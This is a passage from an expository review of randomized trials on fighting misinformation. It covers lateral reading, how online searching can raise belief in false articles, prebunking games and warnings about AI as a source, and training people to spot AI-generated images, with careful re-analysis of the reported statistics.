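Platforms have often preferred something shorter than a lesson. Facebook showed users in many countries a list of tips for spotting false news, which told them to watch for odd formatting and to look for other reports of the same story. In 2020, Andrew Guess and colleagues published randomized tests of these tips in the United States and India. Kamali, Gerstner and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination of Real and AI-Generated Images*, report as the main result that discernment improved by 26.5% in the United States, but that the tips had no effect in a population that used social media little. The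 26.5% is a relative improvement, so if readers without the tips rated true headlines one point higher than false ones, readers with the tips would rate them about 1.27 points higher.

Later authors disagree about how long the effect lasted. Kamali and colleagues write that it did not persist, while *A Health Media Literacy Intervention Increases Skepticism of Both Inaccurate and Accurate Cancer News* describes gains that lasted several weeks. Each account is partly right, because Guess and colleagues could still measure a smaller gain several weeks later in their American sample, but not in their educated online sample in India.

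Tips can also make people more suspicious without making them much better at telling true news from false. The cancer study found that tips made American adults more skeptical of accurate cancer news as well as inaccurate news. *Softly empowering a prosocial expert in the family*, a study in Hungary, did not find this effect with an intervention that cast participants as their family's expert on misinformation. Four weeks later, they rated false political news as less accurate than a control group did, and they rated real political news the same. The gain in discernment, 0.21 standard deviations, was significant on the conventional test, but the study's own Bayesian analysis favored no difference by about four to one, so the result needs repeating.

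### How searching can backfire

People who advise readers to look for other reports assume that those reports are better. Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues (2023), in *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity*, tested this with five experiments in the United States. Soon after publication, they sent popular articles from mainstream and low-quality outlets to participants and, at the same time, to six professional fact-checkers, whose most common verdict counted as the truth. Some participants judged the articles unaided, while others were first encouraged, or in the last experiment required, to search online.

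Searching made people more likely to believe false articles in all five experiments. In the first, it raised the share of false articles that people rated true by 5.7 percentage points, from about 30% to 36%. In the second, the same people judged an article before and after searching. Of those who had correctly called a false article false or misleading, 17.6% changed their answer to "true", while only 5.8% of those who had wrongly rated it true changed their answer to "false or misleading". The effect was almost as large when new participants judged the same articles three to six months later.

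The effect on true articles matters just as much for discernment but got less attention. The table shows the changes in percentage points, with the change in discernment calculated by subtraction.

| Experiment | False articles rated true | True articles rated true | Discernment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. New articles, separate groups | +5.7 | +7.2 | +1.5 |
| 2. New articles, same people before and after | +7.1 | +2.1 | −5.0 |
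| 3. The same articles months later, same people before and after | +6.6 | +4.7 | −1.9 |
| 4. Articles on COVID-19, same people before and after | +6.7 | +3.0 | −3.7 |
| 5. New articles, separate groups, search required | +10.7 | +15.0 | +4.3 |

The increases for true articles in experiments 2 and 4 could be due to chance, as could some of the differences in the last column. Still, the pattern suggests that searching mostly made people more likely to believe whatever they had read. Belief in true articles rose more than belief in false ones when separate groups judged the articles, but less when people had already given an answer before searching.

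The kind of outlet explains part of this. Searching had little effect on belief in true articles from mainstream outlets, which readers may already have trusted. It raised belief in true articles from low-quality outlets by 10.5, 8.1 and 11.5 points in the first three experiments, more each time than for false articles. Readers who have never heard of an outlet look for confirmation, usually find some, and believe the article, but they can also find confirmation for false articles.

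Aslett and colleagues use data voids to explain how searching online can mislead readers. A data void is a topic or phrase for which a search engine has little reliable material to return. Low-quality outlets copy stories from one another and use distinctive phrases that mainstream outlets avoid, so a search for such a phrase returns only copies of the story. This is the copied-source problem from the theory of source checking.

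In the fifth experiment, a browser extension recorded the Google results that participants saw. The researchers used reliability ratings from NewsGuard, a company whose journalists grade news sites. Of the people who searched about a false article, 38% saw at least one unreliable site, compared with 15% of those who searched about a true one. Searching raised belief in false articles among people who got at least 10% of their results from unreliable sites, but it had no detectable effect among those who saw only highly rated sites.

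One article claimed that the United States faced an "engineered famine" because of lockdowns and vaccine mandates. Of the searches for "engineered famine", 63% returned an unreliable site, while none of the searches that mentioned "famine" without "engineered" did. More generally, 77% of the searches that used an article's headline or web address returned an unreliable site, compared with 21% of the others.

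These comparisons are weaker evidence than the main result. The researchers did not assign people to good or bad search results. People with lower digital literacy were more likely to get bad results, and they might have believed the articles more readily whatever results they saw. Aslett and colleagues say that this part of their analysis does not establish cause.

Searching does not always increase belief in falsehoods. In *COVID-19 misinformation on YouTube*, 104 people watched misleading videos and then searched the internet. Their average rating of the content's credibility fell from 2.2 to 1.9. The study included no true videos, so it cannot show whether people became better at judging the content or just more doubtful in general. Still, the result suggests that the effect of searching depends on the topic, the timing and the search results.

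### Can teaching prevent it?

Advising people not to paste the headline into the search box would achieve little by itself, because only about 9% of the searches in the fifth experiment used the headline or web address. Given the rates above, about 26% of all searches returned an unreliable site. If the people who pasted had searched like everyone else, the figure would have been 21%.

The problem extends beyond pasting in whole headlines. *Query Smarter, Trust Better?* (Elsweiler, Donabauer and colleagues, 2025) reanalyzed 765 of the searches about false articles. People who ended up believing an article had used more words from its headline in their searches and had kept using them in later ones. People who recognized it as false used fewer headline words as they went on, searched more often (1.8 times on average, against 1.5), and got results from better-rated outlets.

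Elsweiler and colleagues based advice on these differences and tested it on 200 people. Everyone judged one fresh false article using a search engine. Four groups saw a tip beside the search box, and the fifth saw none.

| Tip | Recognized the article as false |
|---|---|
| None | 60% |
| Read the first paragraph fully before searching | 57% |
| Use your own words | 55% |
| Search several times | 51% |
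| Read all the search results | 78% |

The tips did not significantly improve the quality of the results people found, the outcome the researchers had planned to test. Three of the four groups with tips did slightly worse than the group without. The advice to read all the results looks promising and resembles the fact-checkers' click restraint, but with about 40 people in each group, an 18-point difference could easily be chance, particularly when it is the best of four results. Every article was also false, so a tip that made people generally suspicious would have looked just as good.

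Longer teaching has a better chance because it changes what people search for. A lateral reader looks up the outlet before the claim. Someone checking the site that published the famine article would search for its record and would not need to use the phrase "engineered famine". The German trial also offers some reassurance about searching for claims, which had backfired in the American experiments. Its second strategy taught people to do this, and it raised trust in trustworthy sources without increasing belief in falsehoods. The two sets of experiments also differed in country, articles and date, so the teaching may not explain the better result.

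Reliable search results may also not be enough to help readers reject false stories. In the fifth American experiment, people who saw only highly rated sites believed false articles about as often as people who had not searched. Reliable outlets often don't cover an obscure false story, and a reader who finds nothing against it may see no reason to doubt it. Teaching people to avoid unreliable results could therefore remove the harm of searching without making it useful. To benefit, readers also have to learn how to interpret a lack of coverage, which means different things depending on the story's age.

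### Untested conditions

These trials mostly tested ordinary misinformation. Participants judged articles, industry-funded websites and photographs with false captions. Brodsky and colleagues, for example, used a picture of deformed flowers that someone had posted as evidence of damage from the Fukushima nuclear accident. At least one student used a reverse image search and found a page that explained the flowers. Lateral reading is thus well tested on photographs reused with false captions, a problem that detectors cannot solve.

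AI-made images are different because they often have no original to find. A reverse image search for a new synthetic picture of a bridge collapse will turn up nothing, or only copies of the same post. The reader must then rely on reports about the bridge, and there may be none for the first few hours. None of the trials above measured what readers trained in source checking conclude from an empty search. One discouraging result comes from Aslett and colleagues' second experiment, in which people without that training who could not decide about a false article moved toward "true" more often than toward "false" after searching.

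Lateral reading should still work about as well on AI-written text, because it doesn't depend on the style of the writing. Tips about odd formatting or clumsy wording should work less well, since language models write fluently. Both predictions are plausible but largely untested. Most of these trials also took place before it became common to ask a chatbot instead of using a search engine.

A more serious limitation is that nearly every trial told participants to judge whether items were true, so they knew that some might be false and were looking for them. Pfänder and Altay found that people prompted this way already distinguish true news from false fairly well, and suggest that lack of motivation may be a bigger obstacle than lack of skill. Even willing participants made little effort. In Elsweiler and colleagues' control group, people whose whole task was to check one article searched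 only 1.3 times on average.

The effect of a source-checking course depends on how often people check claims, as well as how well they check them. Suppose people believe 40% of false claims, whether or not they check them, and a course cuts the share they believe after checking to 20%. If they check one false claim in 20 and still believe 40% of the rest, the course reduces their overall belief in false claims by one percentage point. If the course also led them to check one claim in five, the reduction would be four points. The rise in searching in the German trial may therefore matter as much as its small gains in discernment, provided that it continues outside the trial and that the searches lead to better answers.

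Assigning lessons at random also doesn't show who would choose to take one. If volunteers are mostly people who already check their sources, a free public course will help less than its trial suggests. In *Self-Selection into Digital Literacy Interventions Against Misinformation*, Stock, Hertwig and Kozyreva (2026) designed an experiment to study this, using representative samples totaling 7,000 people in Germany and the United States. They assigned some people to a literacy lesson at random and let others choose for themselves.

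## Randomized trials of prebunking and warnings about AI

Most people rarely check claims, so a defense that works only when readers look things up will miss most falsehoods. Prebunking tries to prepare people beforehand to resist falsehoods without looking them up.

### How a prebunk should work

The American psychologist William McGuire developed inoculation theory in the early 1960s. McGuire proposed that a weak attack on a belief would work like a vaccine, leading people to build defenses against stronger attacks. A psychological inoculation has three parts:

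1. A warning that someone may try to mislead you.
2. A weakened example of the misleading argument or trick.
3. A refutation that explains what is wrong with it.

*Inoculating Against Fake News About COVID-19* describes a study in which researchers told participants that some political actors try to mislead people about climate change, and gave them facts and arguments against the misinformation before they saw it in full. This partly protected them against it.

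The warning matters because people who feel safe have no reason to build defenses. But a greater sense of threat does not always bring more resistance. *The Role of Humor in Inoculation Theory* suggests that people need to feel enough threat to start defending themselves, and that any more may add little.

The climate prebunk answered particular false claims, so its makers had to know those claims in advance, which is impossible for fakes that don't exist yet. A technique prebunk instead teaches people to recognize a trick that many falsehoods share, such as scapegoating or impersonating an expert. A source prebunk gives people reasons to distrust the person or system that produces the message. In *Don’t believe them! Reducing misinformation influence through source discreditation* (Ecker, Prike and colleagues, 2024), people relied less on misinformation they had already read after learning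 that its source had a conflict of interest or a poor record.

A technique prebunk can fail when a language model states a falsehood calmly, without any of the tricks the prebunk teaches readers to recognize. A source prebunk against AI teaches readers to distrust it, but AI has no single record or motive. The same chatbot may write an accurate summary for one person and a hoax for another, and readers who distrust AI may reject both.

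### The dispute over games and videos

*Good News about Bad News* (Basol, Roozenbeek and van der Linden, 2020) reports an early controlled test of the *Bad News* game with 196 people. Participants played either the game or Tetris, and rated 18 fake headlines before and after playing. The *Bad News* players became better at spotting the manipulation techniques in the headlines, and more confident in their judgments.

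In *Psychological inoculation improves resilience against misinformation on social media*, Roozenbeek, van der Linden and colleagues (2022) used short videos instead of a game to teach people about techniques such as scapegoating and emotionally manipulative language. Viewers became better at recognizing them, both in online experiments and in a test on YouTube. Watching a video takes less effort than playing a game, but recognizing a technique is a different skill from telling true claims from false ones.

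Modirrousta-Galian and Higham used a method that separates two effects of a prebunk, better judgment and greater suspicion. If people rate headlines from 1 (unreliable) to 7 (reliable), the researcher first counts only ratings of 7 as "true", then ratings of 6 or 7, and so on down the scale. Each cutoff gives the share of true headlines and the share of false ones that people accept. These pairs form a curve, and the area under it is the human judge's AUROC. Greater suspicion moves a person along the same curve, while better judgment moves them to a higher one.

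The table gives results of this method for several experiments with *Bad News*, taken from *Re-examining the bad news game* (Seabrooke, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham, 2025). Changes are in standard deviations, and an asterisk marks those that could easily be due to chance.

| Experiment | Participants | Better at telling true from false | More inclined to answer "false" |
|---|---|---|---|
| First test of the game, 2019 | about 14,000 | 0.17 | 0.40 |
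| Test against Tetris, 2020 (players of *Bad News*) | about 200 in both groups | 0.09* | 0.47 |
| Test on real-world misinformation, 2022 | 1,216 | 0.02* | 0.37 |
| Test in India, 2023 | 1,002 | 0.45 | 0.15 |
| Repeat with Indian participants, 2025 | 150 | −0.04* | 0.10* |
| Game alone, 2024 | 2,558 in both groups | −0.05* | 0.35 |
| Game followed by feedback exercises, 2024 | (same experiment) | 0.06 | 0.16 |

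In most rows, the game made people much more suspicious but hardly any better at telling true headlines from false ones. The 2019 gain is doubtful because the study used only two true headlines, both widely reported, and people already rated them near the top of the scale before playing.

The gain in India was larger, but all participants saw the same two sets of headlines in the same order, one before the game and one after. If the second set was easier, scores would have risen even if the game had no effect. Seabrooke and colleagues repeated the test but reversed the order for half of the participants. The average AUROC was 73% before the game and 72% after it. The study had too few participants (150) to rule out a small gain, and each person rated only two true headlines at a time, but it would almost certainly have detected a gain as large as the original one.

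*Mixed News about the Bad News Game* (Graham, Skov and colleagues, 2023) reports a similar result. Four teams of psychology students each repeated the experiment of Basol and colleagues with more true tweets. All four found that the game reduced belief in false tweets, as in the original, but also reduced belief in true tweets by the same amount or almost the same.

*Technique-based inoculation against real-world misinformation*, the source of the 2022 row, reported that players' discernment improved, mainly because they trusted misinformation less. That result is based on average ratings, and the other method showed almost no gain in the same data. In a second experiment, ratings of real news fell for one set of headlines and rose for another, so the choice of headlines affects the result.

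The experiments may also exaggerate suspicion. Most *Bad News* tests use many more false headlines than true ones, and people who notice this have good reason to answer "false" more often. Some defenders add that reputable outlets also use sensational language, so slightly less trust in such stories may be healthy. That may be true of sensational reports, but readers don't benefit from losing trust in plain, accurate ones.

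Simchon and colleagues analyzed 33 experiments and found that games and videos both improved people's judgment without making them more suspicious. However, *The Impact of Prebunking Interventions Against Misinformation on Discrimination Ability and Criterion*, an analysis of 30 experiments with 30,530 participants, found that inoculation and media literacy training made people stricter but not better at judging. An older review, *Psychological Inoculation for Credibility Assessment, Sharing Intention, and Discernment of Misinformation*, covers 42 studies, but it cannot settle the disagreement because only 12 of them reported how well people told credible items from others.

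Stafford, an outside psychologist who wrote about the dispute in *Helping people spot misinformation*, points out that the 33 experiments all came from the same extended research group. If they share a flaw, such as false items with unrealistically obvious signs of manipulation, the pooled result has it too. The reply still made Stafford more confident that inoculation works.

The choice of false items probably matters most. If a game teaches people to distrust emotional language, and the test pairs emotional falsehoods with calm true reports, players will improve at judging items of that kind. They will gain much less if the test also includes a true headline about grieving parents and a false one in the style of a government notice. Seabrooke and colleagues note that reputable newspapers also publish polarized coverage, although polarization is one of the game's six warning signs. They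 add that the game gives people little practice in recognizing true news.

The two 2024 groups in the table suggest that exercises with feedback could be a remedy. People who did them after the game became less than half as suspicious as those who only played it. Their judgment also improved, but only by 0.06, which would put the average player ahead of about 52% of people before the game.

Prebunking does not always make people more suspicious of true statements. In *Psychological inoculation strategies to fight climate disinformation across 12 countries*, people who received a prebunk about accuracy were 0.11 standard deviations better at judging false statements that favored delaying climate action. Their judgments of true statements, and of false statements that favored climate action, stayed about the same. The gain was small and came from an exploratory analysis.

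In the analysis of 30 experiments, paying people to be accurate worked better than lessons, improving their judgment without making them stricter. This supports the idea that many people can already tell true news from false but don't make the effort. Payment is not much help in practice, though, because paying readers for every headline they judge isn't realistic.

### Warning people about AI as a source

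In *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking*, Spearing, Gile and colleagues (2025) tested a prebunk discrediting AI as a source in two experiments with 1,223 American adults. Participants read a one-sided article in favor of trickle-down economics, the theory that tax cuts for the rich benefit everyone. The researchers produced the article with ChatGPT and edited it, as a propagandist might. Its byline named either a human author, "Alex Kennedy", or ChatGPT. A control group read something harmless. Afterwards, everyone rated their agreement with statements about the theory and their trust in AI-generated information.

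In the first experiment, with 603 people, some of those who saw ChatGPT's byline also got one of three messages:

- A 174-word prebunk before the article explained that AI can reproduce human biases and invent facts.
- A passage before the article praised the knowledge and safeguards of AI systems.
- A disclaimer after the article repeated ChatGPT's own: "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info."

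None of the three changed how much the article influenced people. The prebunk lowered their trust in AI in general, so they had understood and accepted its message, but it didn't change their beliefs about taxes. The byline made no significant difference either. Spearing and colleagues suggest that readers had become wary of AI but didn't know enough economics to find the flaws in the article.

For the second experiment, with 620 people, the researchers asked ChatGPT for outright fabrications. One argument cited a nonexistent professor who had supposedly found that tax incentives raised innovation by 30%. The researchers lengthened the prebunk to 301 words and warned readers that AI tools invent experts and statistics. After the article, they added a 77-word correction that told readers fact-checkers had found some of the article's arguments misleading and listed criticisms of the theory.

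The table shows how much each message reduced the article's influence. The article alone shifted people's views by about 0.85 standard deviations. That figure and the one for the combination follow from the published test statistics, assuming equal group sizes.

| Message | Reduction in influence (standard deviations) | Share of the article's influence removed |
|---|---|---|
| Prebunk before the article | 0.25 | 29% |
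| Correction after the article | 0.36 | 42% |
| Both | 0.65 | 76% |

The reduction from the prebunk alone was not statistically significant, but with about 100 people in each group, the experiment would miss a true effect of this size more than half the time. The prebunk and the correction did not differ significantly from each other. Their combined effect was close to the sum of their separate effects, so the prebunk probably helped a little in this experiment.

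About a quarter of the misleading article's influence may have remained among people who got both messages, so Spearing and colleagues' conclusion that only the combination eliminated it is a little too strong. They could not distinguish these people from those who never read the article, but their Bayesian test favored "no difference" by only about two to one.

The prebunk worked better in the second experiment than in the first, where the reduction was about 0.07. Chance may explain this, but the second prebunk also described the tricks that the article used, which made it partly a technique prebunk. Readers learned that AI invents experts and then read an article with an invented expert. Few readers outside an experiment will get a warning that matches the next article so closely.

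The study's most serious gap is that nobody who got the prebunk read an accurate article by ChatGPT. Readers who have learned to distrust AI may also discount accurate AI-written text, and the study could not detect this. The correction is also limited, because someone must first find the false article and check it.

### Explaining what AI can do

News reports often warn that AI can fabricate convincing pictures and articles. Tulin, Pantazi and colleagues (2025), in *Echoes of Doubt*, tested the effect of such warnings on 897 Canadian adults in November 2023. One group watched a roughly two-minute video showing how ChatGPT and the image generator Midjourney could produce a fake report of Vladimir Putin's conviction for war crimes. Another group watched a video of the same tools making art, including a poem. A control group saw no video.

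All three groups then judged eight news items, each with a headline and a picture. Four were genuine, and four were false and AI-made. Participants had to say whether the event had happened, not how the picture was made.

People who had watched the disinformation video called more items fake than the control group did. The odds ratio was 1.16, equivalent to a rise from 50% of items called fake to about 54%. The increase was similar for genuine and false news. Their ability to tell genuine from false news, measured by d′, was 0.14, against 0.12 in the control group. The art video produced a smaller increase in "fake" answers, which could be due to chance.

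This result suggests that warnings about AI breed distrust, and it is usually cited as evidence for that, but the evidence is weaker than it looks. The main analysis treated each person's eight answers as if they came from eight different people, which makes chance differences look more reliable. When the researchers calculated one bias score for each person, the groups did not differ significantly. The finding that the video failed to improve people's judgment is firmer, since d′ barely changed.

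The average d′ across all groups was 0.15, which corresponds to an AUROC of about 54%, hardly better than guessing. The researchers had chosen items that were neither obviously true nor obviously false, so people may do better with everyday news.

The video gave only the warning, which is the first part of an inoculation. It did not explain how to check a report or how to spot a synthetic image, a skill that other trials have tried to teach. People who learn only that convincing fakes exist can only respond by doubting more. Many viewers of the disinformation video wrote that it scared them and that they no longer knew "what to believe". One such video has a small effect, but people see this message repeatedly in the news, and no one has measured the effect of that repetition.

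### A briefing drawn from fact-checks

Guo, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism*, tried to build a better prebunk for teaching people about persuasive techniques. Games like *Bad News* teach techniques that researchers chose themselves. Guo and colleagues instead collected 214,646 claims that 236 fact-checking organizations had examined in 51 languages between 2019 and April 2024. A language model listed the persuasive tactics in each claim, and two researchers sorted the tactics into 48 strategies and then 13 groups.

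Appeals to authority and appeals to emotion each appeared in about 65% of the claims, and appeals to fear in 30%. Conspiracy theories, fabricated information and fear tended to appear together, including in all 15 of the languages with the most claims.

A tactic is useful as a warning sign only if false claims use it more often than true ones do. The frequencies among fact-checked claims can't show that, because fact-checkers mostly examine claims they suspect, and only 4.3% of the claims in the collection were rated true. If 65% of true news stories also cite an authority, then an appeal to authority doesn't help readers tell true claims from false ones.

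Guo and colleagues dealt with part of this problem by adding a reminder that a persuasion strategy describes how someone presents a claim, and does not show that the claim is false. In July 2026, they randomly assigned 749 American adults to one of five conditions:

- no briefing
- the reminder alone
- a prompt to think about accuracy
- the list of strategies, with practice on three claims
- the full briefing, which combined the list, the practice and the reminder

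Each person then used a seven-point scale to rate how believable 20 claims were. Seven were true, and the other 13 were false claims that GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model, had written about events after October 2023.

The full briefing raised discernment by 0.23 points, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.39 after adjustment for multiple tests). It raised discernment by 0.42 points on claims about unfamiliar topics (95% confidence interval 0.03 to 0.80), but by only 0.04 on familiar topics. The researchers had planned this comparison in advance, and the effect of the briefings depended on familiarity. For scale, discernment on claims about unfamiliar topics without a briefing was 1.20 points among people who leaned Republican and 2.02 among those who leaned Democratic.

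Belief in true claims was almost identical in all five groups, at 5.08 or 5.09 points. This is the most encouraging result, because *Bad News* and the Canadian videos did badly on this measure. The briefing seems to have worked by making people doubt the false claims, whose ratings fell by 0.23 points.

There are several reasons for caution:

- The gain on unfamiliar claims could be close to zero, as the confidence interval shows. People also reported their familiarity after the briefing, which might have changed their answers.
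- In the two groups that had to study the strategies, 15% of people dropped out, compared with 8% in the others. Those who remained may have been more motivated. When Guo and colleagues allowed for this, the estimates stayed positive but became imprecise.
- People seldom used the lesson openly. They named one of the taught strategies in 4.1% of their explanations for false claims, compared with 1.3% without a briefing.
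- The experiment was too small to settle the overall effect. If the true gain is as small as the measured one, a trial would need about 700 people in each group to have a good chance of finding it, and this one had about 150.

The pattern still makes sense, because a person who knows the topic can judge a claim on its content and has little use for clues in its wording. The briefing might therefore help most in the first minutes after an event, when a search turns up no coverage. Guo and colleagues did not test this directly, because the events in their claims were no longer new when people rated them.

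They also gave the same briefings to a language model, GPT-4o-mini, which rated the claims while playing the part of 50 different American adults. The claims concerned events after the end of its training data. The model benefited far more than people did:

| Briefing | Discernment of GPT-4o-mini (points) | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.77 | 68% |
| Accuracy prompt | 0.77 | 67% |
| List of strategies | 1.61 | 82% |
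| Full briefing | 2.06 | 81% |

The full briefing raised the model's discernment by 1.29 points, more than five times the gain in people. The model rated true claims as more credible and false ones as less credible. The last column shows that adding the reminder to the list spread the ratings further apart without improving the model's ranking of the claims. Higham and colleagues warned about this problem with average ratings, and it occurs in models too.

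The briefing helped Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash only when it included the reminder. On a test using false claims about which the model had no reliable information, its discernment was 0.88 points without a briefing. The list of strategies alone lowered this to 0.44 because the model began to distrust true claims, while the full briefing, which included the reminder, raised it to 1.96. In a 2024 trial by Gordon Pennycook and colleagues, which Guo and colleagues cite, people likewise benefited from a prebunk about emotional language only when they were also prompted to think about accuracy. Teaching people or models to spot tricks seems safer when the lesson also reminds them to consider whether the claim is true.

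Both models are now old, and stronger ones may gain less from such a briefing or need none. The materials also have a weakness that affects the results for both models and people. GPT-4o wrote every false claim, while the researchers compiled every true one from news outlets and official sources, so a judge who sensed the style of AI writing could have used it as a clue to falsehood. That clue would fail in ordinary life, where people also use chatbots to write true things.

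The same knowledge can help a propagandist. When GPT-4o had the list of strategies and their combinations, simulated readers found its false claims more believable (2.94 points instead of 2.68). Giving the readers the full briefing more than cancelled this increase. Guo and colleagues ran this test only on language models and used only false claims, so it measured how much the briefing lowered belief, not whether it improved judgment. They share the briefing and the prompts only on request because they fear misuse.

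### What the pooled trials of AI content show

The International Panel on the Information Environment, a Swiss-based consortium of more than 500 researchers, has pooled the experiments on AI-made misinformation. The pooled data cover 60 effects from 24 publications with 33,801 participants, according to the Social Science Research Council's summary, *New Synthesis Report*.

The analysis found that people in more recent studies rated AI-written misinformation as more accurate and credible than people in older studies did, but were more skeptical of deepfakes and other synthetic images. Valenzuela and Herasimenka, who work with the panel, attribute this skepticism to crude fakes that people have learned to mock, such as images of hands with seven fingers.

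The trend in images may not last, because newer generators make far fewer such mistakes than the older ones tested in the analysis. Lower belief in fake pictures may also reflect more suspicion of all pictures, including authentic ones. In addition, the studies being compared differ in their participants and topics as well as their dates.

Preventive corrective information, as the panel calls it, worked more consistently than any other countermeasure. Valenzuela and Herasimenka describe it as short explanations of how AI systems produce content, reminders that these systems make errors, and prompts to think about accuracy. In the studies they reviewed, such messages lowered the perceived credibility of misinformation by 0.17 to 0.43 standard deviations. With an effect of that size, the average person who got a message would be more skeptical of a falsehood than 57% to 67% of people who did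 not. Labels such as "AI-generated" had modest effects on average, and these varied so much with wording and design that the panel advises against relying on labels alone.

The average effect that Valenzuela and Herasimenka quote sounds more optimistic than the individual trials. Spearing and colleagues gave people an explanation of how AI goes wrong, which had an effect of about 0.07 in one experiment and 0.25 in the other. Their disclaimer had no effect, and the accuracy prompt that Guo and colleagues tested did not significantly improve discernment. Averages over many studies can be more reliable than any one trial, but this one measures the perceived credibility of misinformation, which would also fall if messages merely made people more suspicious of everything. The *Bad News* game was a success by this measure from the start.

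Most of the experiments took place in the United States and Western Europe, and most used fixed passages of text. But people increasingly get information by asking chatbots, and Valenzuela and Herasimenka note that chatbots in conversation appear to be much more persuasive than static messages. A prebunk that helps someone resist an article may work less well against a chatbot that can answer each doubt as they raise it.

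## Experiments on training people to spot synthetic images

Artifact training teaches people to examine a picture for signs that a generator made it, such as a hand with merged fingers, whereas source checking and prebunking teach them to question a claim or whoever makes it. A trained person does the same job as an automated detector, so both struggle with recycled photographs and are subject to the limit set by total variation distance (TV). But examining a picture takes only seconds, and it works even when a search can't find anything yet.

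### Five kinds of flaw

Kamali and colleagues sort the flaws in synthetic images into five kinds. Geissler, Robertson and Feuerriegel (2025) taught the same five, with an example picture for each, in *Designing Effective Digital Literacy Interventions for Boosting Deepfake Discernment*.

| Kind of flaw | What people learn to look for | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Anatomy | Missing, extra or merged fingers, unlikely proportions | Two hands merge, and one that should be a left hand is a right hand |
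| Style | Glossy skin, windswept hair, the look of a magazine or film | A woman's face is too perfect to be real |
| Function | Objects that could not work, unreadable text and logos | A saucer floats under a cup with no hand holding it |
| Physics | Wrong shadows, reflections or perspective | A man brushes his teeth, but his reflection uses the wrong arm |
| Social context | Scenes that are historically wrong or break a culture's rules | Pope Francis wears a fashionable white puffer jacket |

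The first four are generator mistakes, so a better generator makes fewer of them. A better generator would not remove the fifth, because spotting it depends more on knowing about popes than about images. But a deceiver can avoid it by choosing a believable scene, such as a damaged bridge after an earthquake.

### Half an hour with an expert

Kamali and colleagues tested a lesson on the flaws in AI-made images with 32 US government intelligence analysts. Each analyst judged 40 images, attended a 30-minute remote lesson and then judged another 40, which gave 2,544 usable judgments. The lesson used 50 AI-made images and seven real photographs with ordinary faults, such as compression marks, to show that an odd detail does not prove that AI made a picture.

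The researchers split 97 test images into two halves, A and B. Some analysts, chosen at random, saw half A before the lesson and half B after it, and the others saw them in the opposite order. Each half therefore served as its own control, because one group judged it before training and the other after.

Kamali and colleagues report that the lesson raised accuracy by 9 percentage points from a baseline of 72% (95% confidence interval 2.7 to 15.4). They attribute most of this to real photographs, on which accuracy rose by 14.2 points (0.7 to 27.7), compared with 4 points on AI-made images (−5.8 to 13.8). This would be an unusual success, since earlier lessons tended to make people doubt real photographs. However, their published regression results show a smaller and different effect.

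| Order of images | Correct before the lesson | Correct after the lesson | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half A, then half B | 72% | 73% | +1 |
| Half B, then half A | 68% | 78% | +10 |

The reported 9 points are the difference between the two groups' changes in accuracy, 10 minus 1. Both groups took the lesson, so any gain it gave them equally cancels out in this subtraction. The difference mostly shows that half A was easier than half B. The effect of the lesson is the average of the two changes, about 5.5 points, with a plausible range of roughly 2 to 9.

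The same correction reverses the finding about real photographs. Accuracy rose by about 3 percentage points on real photographs and 8 on AI-made images. The paper's signal detection analysis, which averages the two groups, is consistent with the corrected figures, since d′ rose by 0.36 and the cutoff moved slightly toward answering "AI". The paper also uses the faulty calculation to report a gain of 39.8 points on portraits. Analysts had already judged 69% of portraits correctly, so that gain would have put them above 100%.

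The lesson improved analysts' ability to tell synthetic images from real ones, with a statistically significant rise in d′ (p = 0.003). There is no sign that they came to distrust real photographs, although a sample of 32 people cannot rule out a small loss of trust. Their written explanations also became more precise. Before the lesson, analysts wrote comments such as "something looks off", and afterwards one wrote "chair seats don't levitate, usually". Before the lesson, the analysts had done no better than members of the public, who scored about 75% on the larger collection from which the images came.

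### Examples, checklists and games

An expert cannot teach millions of people in person, so Geissler and colleagues compared five lessons that a platform could show to anyone. They randomly assigned American adults to one of these lessons or to none:

- short text hints about the five kinds of flaw
- the same hints, each with an example picture
- a game in which players had 30 seconds to click on the flaw in each picture
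- ten practice images, with feedback on each answer
- a paragraph about how image generators work

Each person then judged 15 images, ten of them AI-made. After excluding careless participants, the first study had 1,112 people and a repeat of it had 561. The table shows accuracy without a lesson, then the change in percentage points from each lesson.

| Lesson | First study: fakes | First study: real photographs | Second study: fakes | Second study: real photographs |
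|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.3% | 84.0% | 68.5% | 83.3% |
| Text hints | +7.5 | −1.0 | +11.3 | −5.6 |
| Hints with example pictures | +13.0 | −4.0 | +12.6 | −0.2 |
| Game | +4.4 | −2.6 | +9.2 | −8.5 |
| Practice with feedback | −1.3 | +0.3 | +0.7 | +1.7 |
| Explanation of generators | +3.2 | 0.0 | +3.3 | −3.1 |

Hints with example pictures worked best in both studies. In the second study, people who played the game caught 9.2 percentage points more fakes but also wrongly rejected 8.5 percentage points more real photographs, so the game mostly made them more suspicious of images in general. Ten practice images were probably too few to learn from.

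Geissler and colleagues conclude that the lessons did not make people more skeptical of real photographs, except for the game in the second study, but the evidence is weak. Text hints, example pictures and the game each lowered accuracy on real photographs in both studies, though most of these losses could be due to chance. They also tested whether each lesson's effect on real photographs stayed within 5 points in either direction, and the results were inconclusive. In the first study, the hints with example pictures could have lowered accuracy by as much as 9 points.

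Even a small increase in false alarms matters when fakes are rare. If 2% of the images a person sees are synthetic, the first study's results imply that only about 7% of the images an untrained person calls fake would be fake. After the hints with example pictures, the figure would still be about 7%, because the extra false alarms offset the extra fakes caught. Based on the second study, it would rise from about 8% to 9%. People may answer "fake" less often in ordinary life than in an experiment about fakes, so these figures are only a rough guide.

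Bray, Johnson and Kleinberg (2022), in *Testing Human Ability To Detect "Deepfake" Images of Human Faces*, showed 280 people portraits that were either real or AI-made. One group first looked at labeled synthetic faces, another read a list of typical flaws, a third got the list with reminders, and a control group got no help. None of the three kinds of help significantly improved accuracy, which was 62% overall. People were highly confident in both their right and wrong answers, even on the one image in five that most of them misjudged.

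This result does not necessarily contradict the gain from text hints in the later study. A trial with about 70 people in each group can reliably detect only differences of about half a standard deviation or more, but the text hints improved detection by about a third of one. Portraits also contain fewer clues, since they rarely show hands, objects or signs.

### Training with faces

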